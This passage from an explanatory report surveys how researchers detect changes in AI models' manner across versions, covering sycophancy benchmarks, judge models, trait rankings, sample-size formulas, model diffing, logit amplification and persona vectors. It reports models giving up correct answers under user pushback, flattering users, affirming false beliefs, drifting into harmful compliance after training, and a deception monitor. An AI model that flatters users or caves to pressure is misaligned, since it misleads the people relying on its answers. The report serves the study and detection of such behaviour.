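| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | OpenAI, sycophantic answers | 14.5% | under 6% |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | Kim, diagnoses | 61.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | Kim, yes/no/maybe | 92.3% | 82.6% |
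| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | Kim, diagnoses | 8.1% | 18.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | Kim, yes/no/maybe | 64.6% | 50.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 → Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, average on a scale of 1–10 | 1.77 | 1.60 |

GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o on all three tests. The rate of sycophancy fell by 73 per cent for diagnoses, by about 10 per cent for the yes/no/maybe questions, and by at least 58 per cent on OpenAI's own test. The difference between the first two figures, which come from Kim and colleagues' two datasets, is partly due to how the change is expressed. GPT-5 stuck to its answer slightly more than twice as often as GPT-4o in both datasets, but GPT-4o so rarely did so on the yes/no/maybe questions that doubling the rate reduced sycophancy only slightly.

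For Gemini, even the direction of the change depends on the dataset. Gemini 3 Pro gave in more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro over diagnoses and less often over yes/no/maybe questions. Both differences are too large to be sampling noise. A developer that had run only one of these tests could fairly have reported an improvement or a decline, depending on which one it ran.

Sticking to an answer is also not clearly good when the answer is wrong, but Kim and colleagues count every change as sycophantic, whether or not the first answer was correct. On the yes/no/maybe questions, GPT-5 abandoned 88.4 per cent of its correct answers and 68.4 per cent of its incorrect ones. Since 70.9 per cent of its first answers were correct, it kept about 8 correct and 9 incorrect answers out of every 100 questions, so more than half of its measured resistance was to changing wrong answers.

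Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that models are more confident when they are wrong. The format may also contribute. They noticed that models tended to choose "maybe" and stay with it, and "maybe" is hard for a user to contradict. If "maybe" is often the wrong answer, wrong answers would look unusually firm.

Of the three developers' models, Gemini models resisted most and Claude models least. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept only 4.7 per cent of its diagnoses. Wu and colleagues point out that SycEval ranks the developers differently, which is true of its overall rate. Its right-to-wrong rate gives the same order as Kim and colleagues found, but this is weak confirmation because three developers can be ranked in only six ways and SycEval tested older models.

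The set-up may also have put Claude at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues capped its replies at 300 tokens and left its extended thinking off, but used the default settings for the other models. Claude also refused to answer the yes/no/maybe questions under the original system prompt, so the researchers wrote a different one for it. These problems don't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.

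### Where the developers' series break

The developers' scores in the table can't form a single series because OpenAI's figure is a share of answers and Anthropic's is an average rating of whole conversations. Anthropic's definition of sycophancy also includes excessive contrition, so a model that apologises too much would score worse even if it never flattered anyone. OpenAI's own scores don't all belong in one series either. For example, a score on the emotional-reliance test it added in October 2025 can't extend the series that began with GPT-4o's 14.5 per cent.

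Comparisons within one system card are more reliable, because both models went through the same audit. Anthropic ran about 4,000 automated investigations of each. An average of 1.60 is close to the minimum of 1, but it could reflect either a slight, common fault (60 per cent of conversations scored 2 and the rest scored 1) or a rare, extreme one (about 7 per cent scored 10 and the rest scored 1). The full distribution of scores would show which.

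The difference of 0.17 between the two Claude models is small, but it's unlikely to be due to chance. Even if every score were either 1 or 10, the most spread-out case possible, the difference would be about three times its standard error. This assumes the investigations are independent, which they may not be if many start from the same scenario.

A model's score on one sycophancy test is a poor guide to its scores on others. *PARROT* reports weak correlations, below 0.3, between Syco-bench's tests, so scores on one test account for less than 9 per cent of the variation in scores on another. A claim that a new version is "less sycophantic" should therefore specify the test.

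### From a cold GPT-5 to an overfamiliar GPT-5.1

Making a model less flattering can also draw complaints. Krishna and colleagues recount that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, users complained that the new model was colder and more mechanical. Three months later, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI was still adjusting the tone in early 2026, through small changes to GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant.

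By September the debate had shifted from warmth to clarity, which was the subject of OpenAI's note on GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Wu and colleagues observe that OpenAI illustrated the promised improvement in clarity with selected side-by-side examples but gave no overall figures, so outsiders can't tell how often it occurs.

The people who found GPT-5 cold and the people who found GPT-5.1 too familiar may be different people, so these complaints don't show that OpenAI overcorrected each time. A default manner has to serve both groups. Still, the complaints make clear that a warmer model was an obvious request for OpenAI to grant, and an experiment published in *Nature* suggests that making a model warmer can have significant drawbacks.

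Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models to sound warmer: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, the warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on consequential tasks. They also affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same, so a developer relying on them would not have noticed the increase in errors.

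This experiment is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of commercial versions, because the researchers took one model and deliberately changed its warmth, while GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways. But it doesn't show that every warm commercial model is less accurate. A developer can train for warmth and accuracy at the same time, or change the tone through the system prompt without changing the weights.

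Cheng and colleagues tested tone separately from substance by giving some participants replies in a warm, human-like style and others replies in a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends, while endorsement had a large effect on both. A friendly tone seems harmless to the reader's judgement as long as the content stays the same. Ibrahim and colleagues' models are dangerous because their content changed with the tone.

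### Ranking 144 traits by pairwise choice

A test for sycophancy or warmth can miss changes in other traits. Krishna and colleagues tried to profile a whole persona. Using a list of 144 traits, such as "structured", "poetic" and "patient", they ran the same test 10,256 times on each model. Each time, they gave the model a system prompt with two traits and an instruction to adopt one of them, without specifying which. The model then answered a message, and GLM-4.5 Air judged which trait the answer displayed.

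The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Like Arena's Bradley-Terry model, it predicts results from the difference between two ratings. For traits rated A and B, the usual formula is:

Expected result for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400))

After each contest, the rating moves towards the actual result, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

New rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

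K controls how far ratings move after each contest. If two traits both start at 1,000 and K is 32, the winner moves to 1,016 and the loser to 984. A trait gains more for beating a much higher-rated one, because it was less likely to win. Each trait took part in about 142 contests per model, enough for its rating to settle near a level that reflects how readily the model adopts it.

Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, the ranking shifted towards a more sober manner:

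| Trait | Rank in GPT-4o | Rank in GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | 9 | 1 |
| Patient | 79 | 17 |
| Poetic | 29 | 124 |
| Mystical | 111 | 136 |

"Conservative" rose 61 places, while "idealistic" fell 62, "nostalgic" 52 and "enthusiastic" 47. GPT-5.1's creative traits had an average rating of 757. On the usual Elo scale, a trait with that rating would win about one contest in five against a trait with the neutral rating of 1,000.

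GPT-5.1's ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with GPT-4o's and 0.91 with that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another company. By this measure, GPT-5.1's persona was closer to a competitor's than to its predecessor's. Krishna and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 share a base model. If they do, the differences between them come from later training, which would make this comparison some of the better outside evidence of how that training changed a persona.

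The shift is consistent with the complaint that GPT-5 was cold, but harder to reconcile with the complaint that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. Both complaints could be right if GPT-5.1 was warmer than GPT-5 but cooler than GPT-4o. Krishna and colleagues tested no model between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, so their data can't confirm this.

They also found that nine models from different developers largely agreed on the highest and lowest traits and disagreed most about those in the middle, such as "playful". They see each model's distinct personality in that middle range. Some of this pattern is probably an artefact of using ranks, because when many traits have nearly equal ratings, a small random change can move one past a dozen others. Such changes are much less likely to explain the 95-place fall of "poetic".

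A more basic limit is that the method records which traits a model chooses when they are offered by name. Every model ranked "sycophantic" among its bottom 15, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which abandoned 95 per cent of its diagnoses under pushback in Kim and colleagues' test. A model can evidently avoid sycophancy when the trait is named and still give in when a user disagrees. The ratings also come from single replies, and giving in usually takes at least two.

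### Anthropic's value axes

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) studies real conversations, which avoids the artificial choice. Anthropic sampled 309,815 Claude.ai conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The sample drew equally from Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and equally from 20 languages. Claude then marked each of 339 values, such as "encouragement" or "accuracy", as present or absent in its side of each conversation.

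Anthropic then grouped values that tend to occur together, using a statistical method that compresses many variables into a few. This produced four axes, each with a cluster of values at either end. One axis runs from warmth, where replies are encouraging and positive, to rigour, where they stress accuracy and transparency. Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, since people may bring different problems to different models.

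These are the models' average positions, in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations. Cells are blank where Anthropic doesn't list the position among the model's main leanings.

| | Deference or caution | Warmth or rigour | Depth or brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.14 towards deference | 0.17 towards warmth | 0.14 towards brevity |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.09 towards deference | 0.10 towards rigour | 0.08 towards brevity |
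| Opus 4.7 | 0.24 towards caution | | 0.23 towards depth |

On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leaned towards candour about its limitations and Opus 4.6 towards simply carrying out the request.

The largest gap between the two Opus versions is 0.33 standard deviations, on the axis from deference to caution. If positions on this axis follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random conversation with Opus 4.6 about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the versions were identical. A user would need many conversations to be sure of the difference, but Anthropic can detect it easily with about 100,000 conversations per model.

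Anthropic notes that the results match what its staff and users already thought of the models, with Sonnet 4.6 warm and Opus 4.7 inclined to hedge. This is some evidence that the axes measure something real, but weaker evidence that they would detect a change nobody had noticed. The four axes account for only 15 per cent of the variation in the values, so a trait could change a good deal without moving a model along any of them. They also wouldn't detect changes in traits that aren't values, such as a new fondness for goblins.

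Because languages were weighted equally, the averages also poorly describe what most users see. Only a twentieth of the conversations were in English, the language in which Claude was most cautious. It was warmest in Hindi and Arabic. Anthropic's analysis kept the mix of languages fixed across versions. Otherwise, a version could have appeared warmer than the one before it just because more of its users wrote in Hindi.

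A much smaller test reached the opposite conclusion about the two Opus versions. *Measuring Personality Drift Across LLM Model Versions*, which describes the models as of June 2026, gave seven models 30 prompts under the same system prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions, including directness and warmth. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differed by no more than 0.6 points on any dimension, and the write-up calls the two versions "behaviorally indistinguishable". It concludes that minor upgrades are safe for anyone with a good system prompt.

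That conclusion is too strong. The test would probably have missed the difference of 0.33 standard deviations that Anthropic found, even without a system prompt. It ignored differences smaller than a full point, and with 30 prompts per model, a gap of that size would be barely larger than its standard error of about 0.26. The system prompt may still have mattered, because it asked for a particular manner and could have made both versions more alike. But it did not remove every difference between versions, since Opus 4.8 scored 1.1 points more cautious than Opus 4.6 under the same prompt.

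### When the judge changes too

Every score in this section except Arena-style votes from people depends on a model judge, and the choice of judge can change the results. Kim and colleagues scored 500 of their diagnostic cases twice, once with o4-mini and once with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The order of the developers stayed the same, but every model appeared to change its answers less often when Gemini was the judge. For most models outside the Claude family, the largest drop also came one round later. The ranking was therefore more reliable than the rates, and much more reliable than any claim about which kind of pushback works best.

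Researchers usually compare a judge's labels with human labels, but sometimes on only a few examples. Fanous and colleagues used just 20 human labels per dataset. A judge that agreed with all 20 could still have a true accuracy as low as 83 per cent.

Judges also change over time. SycEval used GPT-4o to mark answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which runs the same benchmark, uses GPT-5.4 mini to mark answers and GPT-5.5 to write the rebuttals. SycEval rates from the two studies therefore don't measure quite the same thing, though the newer models may well do both jobs better.

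The effect of a judge's errors follows from a short formula:

Measured rate = true rate × share of sycophantic answers caught + (1 − true rate) × share of other answers wrongly flagged

Suppose 15 per cent of version A's answers and 5 per cent of version B's are sycophantic. The old and new judges both catch 90 per cent of the sycophantic answers, but the new judge wrongly flags more of the answers that aren't sycophantic.

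| | Version A, true rate 15% | Version B, true rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge, wrongly flags 5% | 17.8% | 9.3% |
| New judge, wrongly flags 15% | 26.3% | 18.8% |

A tester who used the same judge for both versions, whether old or new, would find that B is better, though the result would understate the improvement. But a tester who scored A last year with the old judge and B this year with the new one would get 17.8 and then 18.8 per cent, and conclude that sycophancy had risen slightly when it had fallen by two-thirds.

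The same thing can happen without anyone choosing a new judge if testers call the judge through an alias and its developer replaces the model behind it. *MedPRESS* avoids this by using an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, so testers can keep the same copy. A tester who has to change judges can make the scores comparable again by having the new judge rescore version A's answers, if someone saved them.

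## What it takes to detect an amplified trait

Using the same judge for both versions makes their scores comparable, but a difference in scores doesn't prove that training amplified the trait. The developer may have rewritten the system prompt, or users may have started asking different questions. A tester needs to decide exactly what to prove before ruling out these other explanations.

### Four claims about a growing habit

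Reports of a new habit make at least one of four claims, listed here from the easiest to prove to the hardest:

1. The rate changed. The tester has to apply the same measure to both versions, on the same prompts, with enough answers to rule out chance.
2. The rate exceeds a fair baseline. This takes human writing of the same kind, preferably from before ChatGPT.
3. Training caused the change. The tester has to compare the model before and after a stage of training, with the same system prompt and questions. The best test removes the suspected cause and trains the model again.
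4. Model-written training data reinforced the trait. Someone has to train a model twice from the same starting point, once with examples that an earlier model wrote and once without them.

A high ratio to human writing doesn't prove that training amplified a trait, since a model may have had the habit before post-training began.

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the interpretability company Goodfire investigated why the open model OLMo 2 7B began, during preference training, to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. The researchers used probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, to find the training examples responsible. When they removed those examples and retrained the model, the behaviour became significantly less common. Outsiders can't establish the cause of a trait in GPT-5.4 this way, because OpenAI hasn't released the training data.

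The documented cases get about this far:

| Case | Rate changed | Above a fair baseline | Training caused it | Model-written data reinforced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delves" in biomedical abstracts | Yes | Yes, 28 times the expected share in 2024 | Suspected; the direct test was inconclusive | Not tested |
| "Rather than" in GPT models | Yes | Yes, 18 times the rate in 2019 papers | Some support from open reward models | Not tested |
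| Em dashes, Claude Opus 5 to 5.5 | Yes, a fall of about 95% in chat answers | No, Opus 5.5 uses fewer than people | Likely, but untested | Not tested |
| Goblins, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | Yes | Above earlier versions; no human baseline | Strong evidence, but no retraining test | Proposed; creature words found in the data |
| Flattery, GPT-4o in April 2025 | Yes, by OpenAI's account, without figures | OpenAI judged it excessive | OpenAI's early assessment | Not claimed |
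| False beliefs affirmed by models fine-tuned for warmth | Yes | Above the original models | Yes, by experiment | Not tested |
| ChatGPT's swearing, August 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not claimed |

Only the warmth experiment clearly shows that training caused the change, because the researchers made the change themselves. Among the released versions, the goblin case comes closest to showing this. Nobody has published the comparison needed to establish the last claim for any commercial model.

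### How many answers a test needs

Even the easiest claim can take a surprising amount of text. Suppose that a word appears in a share *a* of the old version's answers and a share *b* of the new version's. For rare words, the number of answers needed from each version is roughly:

Answers per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a + b) ÷ (b − a)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of the stated size. Small changes require much larger samples because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates.

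OpenAI reported that use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, but did not report how common the word was. If we assume it started at 1 in 10,000 answers, *a* is 0.0001 and *b* is 0.000275, and the formula gives about 96,000 answers per version. A starting rate of 1 in 1,000 would give 9,600, and 1 in 100,000 would give 960,000.

That calculation applies to someone who already suspects "goblin". A tester who screens 10,000 words at the usual 5 per cent threshold would expect about 500 false alarms even if the two versions were identical. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5 per cent by the number of words, which raises 1.96 in the formula to about 4.56. These are the resulting numbers for four of the increases OpenAI reported, all with the assumed starting rate of 1 in 10,000:

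| Increase | Answers per version, one word tested | Answers per version, 10,000 words screened |
|---|---|---|
| "Gremlin" after GPT-5.1, +52% | 731,000 | 2.7 million |
| "Goblin" from GPT-5.2 to 5.4, Default personality, +64% | 505,000 | 1.9 million |
| "Goblin" after GPT-5.1, +175% | 96,000 | 358,000 |
| "Goblin" from GPT-5.2 to 5.4, Nerdy personality, +3,881% | 2,100 | 7,900 |

Screening for 10,000 words instead of one takes less than four times as many answers. The choice of personality affects the number needed far more. A tester could have found the goblins with a few thousand answers from Nerdy, but would have needed hundreds of thousands from Default. It therefore makes sense to spread a test across several personalities and kinds of task before collecting more answers of one kind.

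Common traits are much easier to detect. In Arena's count, em dashes fell from 15.2 to 0.8 per 1,000 words between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If each word counts as one chance for a dash to appear, the formula gives a required sample of about 600 words per version, or between one and two answers.

Two answers are too few, though, because dashes cluster. An answer with one dash is likely to contain more, so 600 words from a single answer carry less information than the formula assumes. If the variance of the number of dashes per answer were ten times the mean, the test would need about 6,000 words, or 13 answers.

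Answers to the same prompt also resemble each other. If a tester collects *m* answers per prompt, the total has to grow by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ measures how alike answers to the same prompt are in whether they show the trait, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 answers per prompt and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the 96,000 answers rise to about 278,000. Using more prompts with fewer answers each would lower the factor. Giving both versions the same prompts also helps, because a prompt that tends to elicit mentions of goblins will then raise both counts.

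A model can still fail occasionally when a test finds no failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, describe a model trained to avoid a security flaw when it writes code. In 2,000 attempts, it typically never made the mistake, and neither did the original model. The true rate for either could still have been as high as about 3 in 2,000, so these results couldn't show whether the training had helped. Finding out by direct counting took a few hundred thousand attempts.

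A large developer can get samples of this size. Reichherzer and colleagues note that OpenAI ran a deception monitor on its o1 model's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts. ChatGPT's traffic is far larger, so a lack of data can't explain why OpenAI didn't measure the goblins sooner.

### Letting a model describe the differences

Researchers can find a trait that nobody has suspected by giving two versions the same prompts and asking another language model how their answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues did this in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), using 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and software grouped similar ones. A model then summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "version A uses more tables", and a judge tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts.

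Researchers compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025. Their method detected that the preview's formatting was more structured, which Google hadn't documented. A direct count confirmed the difference. Tables appeared in 0.7 per cent of the stable version's answers and 13.9 per cent of the preview's. Equations in LaTeX, a notation for mathematics, appeared in 5.2 per cent and 11.1 per cent.

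This method needs only the models' answers, so anyone with API access can use it. By the sample-size formula, detecting the change in tables takes only about 66 answers per version, so 1,000 prompts were plenty. But the method is seriously weak at detecting rare traits. A word that appears in 2.75 of every 10,000 answers would have about a 24 per cent chance of appearing at all in 1,000.

The method also misses anything the answers don't show. Kempf and colleagues tried it on a model that had learned in training to assume that its user was female. The method correctly detected that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, but it didn't detect the assumption. The model never stated the assumption in its answers to the test prompts, few of which gave it a reason to.

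A model asked to find differences may report some that don't exist. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, guard against this with a blind test. One model proposes a difference after reading about 20 pairs of answers. A second model scores new answers without being told which version wrote them, and the researchers accept the hypothesis only if the scores distinguish the versions. Because they test many hypotheses at once, they control the false-discovery rate, the expected proportion of accepted hypotheses that are wrong, at 5 per cent. This is less strict than a Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of accepting even one wrong hypothesis.

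Pope and colleagues tested the procedure by prompting a Gemini model to adopt 36 different personas, four times each. They then looked for each persona using questions on other topics. In every run, at least one surviving hypothesis identified the persona, and on average 65 per cent of the topics revealed it.

That result is encouraging for detecting broad changes of manner, but the test was fairly easy. The personas came from an instruction in the prompt, which affects every answer, while a habit picked up in training may show in one answer in thousands. Each run also produced up to 35 hypotheses and only one had to match, so success was likely whenever the persona was visible at all.

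### Amplifying the difference between two checkpoints

A developer can make a rare trait easier to see by exaggerating whatever training changed. Before choosing each token, a model gives every candidate a score called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from 2025, compares the logits from before and after training:

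Amplified logit = logit after + α × (logit after − logit before)

An α of 0 gives the trained model's ordinary answers. A larger α pushes the model further in the direction that training moved it.

In an invented example, a model calls a software fault either a "bug" or a "goblin". Before training, the odds of "goblin" against "bug" are 1 to 10,000, and afterwards they are 2.75 to 10,000. Each unit of α multiplies the odds by 2.75 again. With an α of 5, they become 2.75 × 2.75⁵ to 10,000, or about 1 to 23. A tester would see "goblin" within a few dozen answers, even without knowing to look for it.

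Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5 per cent of which was bad. When the researchers asked the model for advice about a marriage, about 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful. Amplification raised the rate to 1 in 30.

The method can also reveal a problem before training ends. In another test, OLMo 2 1B complied with one harmful request in 1 of 100 attempts by the end of a training stage. After 5 per cent of that stage, the unamplified model still refused in all 50,000 attempts, but the amplified version complied in 1 of 25. A developer could have stopped training at that point.

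Amplification exaggerates how often a trait occurs, so Goodfire recommends it only for finding traits, not measuring them. The amount of exaggeration also varies. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) reports six comparisons of a similar technique, in which matching the score of one amplified answer took between 11 and 898 ordinary answers. Amplification raised the scores for two of the behaviours by similar amounts, 48 and 44 points, but the first needed 63 ordinary answers and the second needed 898. A tester therefore can't rank traits by how strongly they appear under amplification.

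Reichherzer and colleagues try to recover the ordinary rate. They amplify the behaviour until it is fairly common, measure it there, and work back along a line:

Estimated rate = amplified rate × e^(−slope × distance)

The distance is how far the amplified model is from the original one. The slope is how fast the logarithm of the rate rises with distance, and the researchers calculate it from the token probabilities of the sampled failures. In their coding example, 124 of the amplified model's 1,024 answers (12.1 per cent) contained the flaw at a distance of 4.5. If the slope were 2 (an invented figure), the original model's rate would be 12.1% × e^(−9), or about 1.5 in 100,000.

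Of 41 estimates checked against direct counts, 37 were within a factor of three. That is impressive for about 1,000 labelled answers, but too imprecise to detect many changes between versions. The 175 per cent rise in "goblin", a factor of 2.75, is within that margin of error. The nearly 40-fold rise under Nerdy would be easy to detect.

A tester may be able to detect favoured words without generating any answers. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs the original and the fine-tuned model over the same texts, counts how often training raised each token's logit, and ranks the tokens by that count. In a test on models with 52 hidden biases, one variant of this count identified relevant tokens for many of the biases, while simpler averages often gave noisy results or none. The method should work much better for a word like "goblin" than for a trait like sycophancy, which has no distinctive vocabulary.

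All these methods except *BLOOM-WILT*'s ordinary sampling need a model's logits at every step, and most need the logits of two closely related models. Developers have these logits, and so does anyone with open-weight models, but commercial APIs generally don't provide them in full.

### Persona vectors

Traits such as sycophancy also leave traces in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it reads and writes. Chen and colleagues used these in 2025 to develop persona vectors, which Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain and extend. To make one, researchers prompt a model to answer the same questions once in a sycophantic manner and once in the opposite manner. A judge discards answers that don't fit. The researchers then average the activations for each group and subtract:

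Persona vector = average activation for the trait − average activation for its opposite

Suppose a model's activations contained only two numbers instead of thousands. If they average (3, 1) for sycophantic answers and (1, 1) for the others, the vector is the difference between them, (2, 0), so only the first number matters for sycophancy. If that number averages 1.2 in one checkpoint's ordinary answers and 1.8 in a later checkpoint's, the model has moved towards the trait. Developers can use this to monitor training or to filter out examples that would make the model more sycophantic. They can also add the vector to the activations to strengthen the trait or subtract it to weaken it, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes.

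Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors at many points in the training of the open model OLMo-3. Vectors from as early as 0.22 per cent of the way through pre-training could change the finished assistant's behaviour. Post-training seems mostly to strengthen or weaken existing traits. Sycophancy fell only during preference training, an example of how comparing checkpoints can link a change to one stage of training. Commercial developers could run the same analysis, but outsiders don't have their checkpoints.

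The method can't find an unsuspected trait, because someone has to describe the trait first. A long list of traits helps. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extracted vectors for 53 traits in two open-weight models. Each trait took around 10 GPU-hours, or some 530 hours for one model, which is manageable for a developer but a lot for an amateur. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also refused to write the "evil" examples, so the researchers had to use a vector from a fine-tuned copy. None of the 53 traits would obviously have caught the goblins, although the reading for "humorous" might have changed.

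Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a tool that does not require researchers to name traits in advance. It breaks two models' activations into features (recurring internal patterns) and looks for features that only one model has. In all five attempts, it found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controlled pro-government answers. With that feature suppressed, the model would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

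The comparison tool can return thousands of features per run, but few of them matter. Anthropic suggests that such a tool might have flagged the sycophancy in the April 2025 GPT-4o update, but it hasn't yet tried the tool on frontier models. Even a flag might not have stopped the release, since OpenAI launched the update despite a warning from its own testers.

| Method | Access needed | Must someone name the trait? | Main weakness |
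|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written descriptions | Answers from both versions | No | Misses rare traits |
| Amplification | Logits of both models | No | Exaggerates the rate |
| *Diff Mining* | Logits of both models | No | Suits words better than manners |
| Persona vectors | Weights | Yes | Covers only the traits on the list |
| Anthropic's feature comparison | Weights of both models | No | Returns thousands of candidates |

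### A protocol for outsiders

Someone with only API access can't establish a cause, but can show convincingly that a rate changed. Wu and colleagues provide most of the framework for doing so. They offer it as a way of measuring traits separately, not as a single score for a model's style. With the sample sizes above and some recent findings about unstable services, it comes to eight steps:

1. Use fixed snapshots of both versions. Record the date and the full set-up for every answer, including the settings left at their defaults.
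2. Test the old version against itself before comparing it with the new one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 2023 models by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time when asked again. A difference between versions means little until it exceeds this kind of noise.
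3. Choose prompts that cover several kinds of task, and give the same ones to both versions. Keep ordinary requests separate from prompts that ask for a particular style, because a model may follow style instructions better without changing its default.
4. Run the old version again beside the new one, in the same days. Scores saved from last summer aren't a safe substitute, even if the model's name is the same.
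5. Repeat the runs over several days, to separate a lasting change from ordinary variation.
6. Look for candidate traits in one set of answers and test them in another, so that regression to the mean doesn't distort the result.
7. Count final answers separately from reasoning, progress messages and tool calls. State which spellings and word forms the search includes, and have people who don't know the version judge whether each use was warranted. Report how often they agree.
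8. Publish the prompts, the answers and the number of answers behind each percentage. Calculate the uncertainty by prompt or conversation, not by sentence.

The old version needs to be run again alongside the new one, because a model can behave differently over time even when its weights are fixed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a fixed model reasoned before 59 per cent of its test answers in June 2026 and before all of them in later runs. The provider had apparently changed how the service decided when to reason, which no API setting could control. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* also reports large changes in how GPT-4o and GPT-5 behaved through the same interface between mid-August and early October.

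Such changes often appear as jumps. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers had several models score the same items twice a day. For most models, the average difference between scores 25 days apart was only 0.06 to 0.14 points larger than between scores one day apart. For Mistral it reached 1.0, because its system had changed during the test. Measuring only at the start and end would have shown the difference but not that the change was sudden.

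Some APIs also return the probabilities of the model's next tokens, which can reveal a change more cheaply than whole answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored these probabilities and detected one change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service between June and December 2025, and one in xAI's grok-4 between July and October. Testers can use such detections to decide when to rerun the style test, but the detections don't show whether the style changed. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the decoded tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the service split text into tokens.

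### ChatGPT's swearing in August 2026

In August 2026, users reported that ChatGPT had started to swear. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* begins with the writer's chat about an anime series, in which ChatGPT used the f-word before he did. His colleagues had noticed the same thing, and a search turned up two Reddit threads about it.

These reports show that ChatGPT sometimes swore, but not that it swore more often than before, because nobody knows how many conversations they came from. To use invented numbers, if ChatGPT wrote 5 billion answers a week and swore without provocation in 1 of every 10 million, 500 people a week would have a reason to post, even if the rate hadn't changed for a year. Once a few posts attract attention, more people notice and report the same thing.

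The screenshots don't show why ChatGPT swore, because a new model, a new rule and a stronger tendency to match the user's tone would all produce the same ones. TechRadar points to OpenAI's Model Spec, under which models should avoid swearing by default, though context can override this. Phonandroid's *ChatGPT est de plus en plus grossier* dates the latest update of the Model Spec to 18 August and suggests that ChatGPT was imitating its users. The TechRadar writer had typed "God damn" earlier in his chat. Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026) notes that the reports coincided with free users' move to GPT-5.6 Luna, though OpenAI hadn't confirmed a connection.

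An outsider could separate some of these explanations by sending two sets of prompts to GPT-5.6 Luna and to the model it replaced. One set would contain no bad language, and the other would add only a mild "God damn" from the user to the same prompts. If Luna swore more than its predecessor only on the second set, it had become more inclined to match its users. If it swore more on both, it had also become more likely to swear when the user hadn't. Detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 answers would take about 10,600 answers from each version on each set. If neither set showed a rise, the cause might still lie in ChatGPT's system prompt or memory, which an API test leaves out.

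The tester would also have to count only what users see. According to TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing*, a later report by the evaluation company Vals found that models swear when they are stuck, and "mostly to themselves". If "to themselves" means in their reasoning or working notes, a count that included those notes could rise sharply while ChatGPT's answers stayed just as polite.
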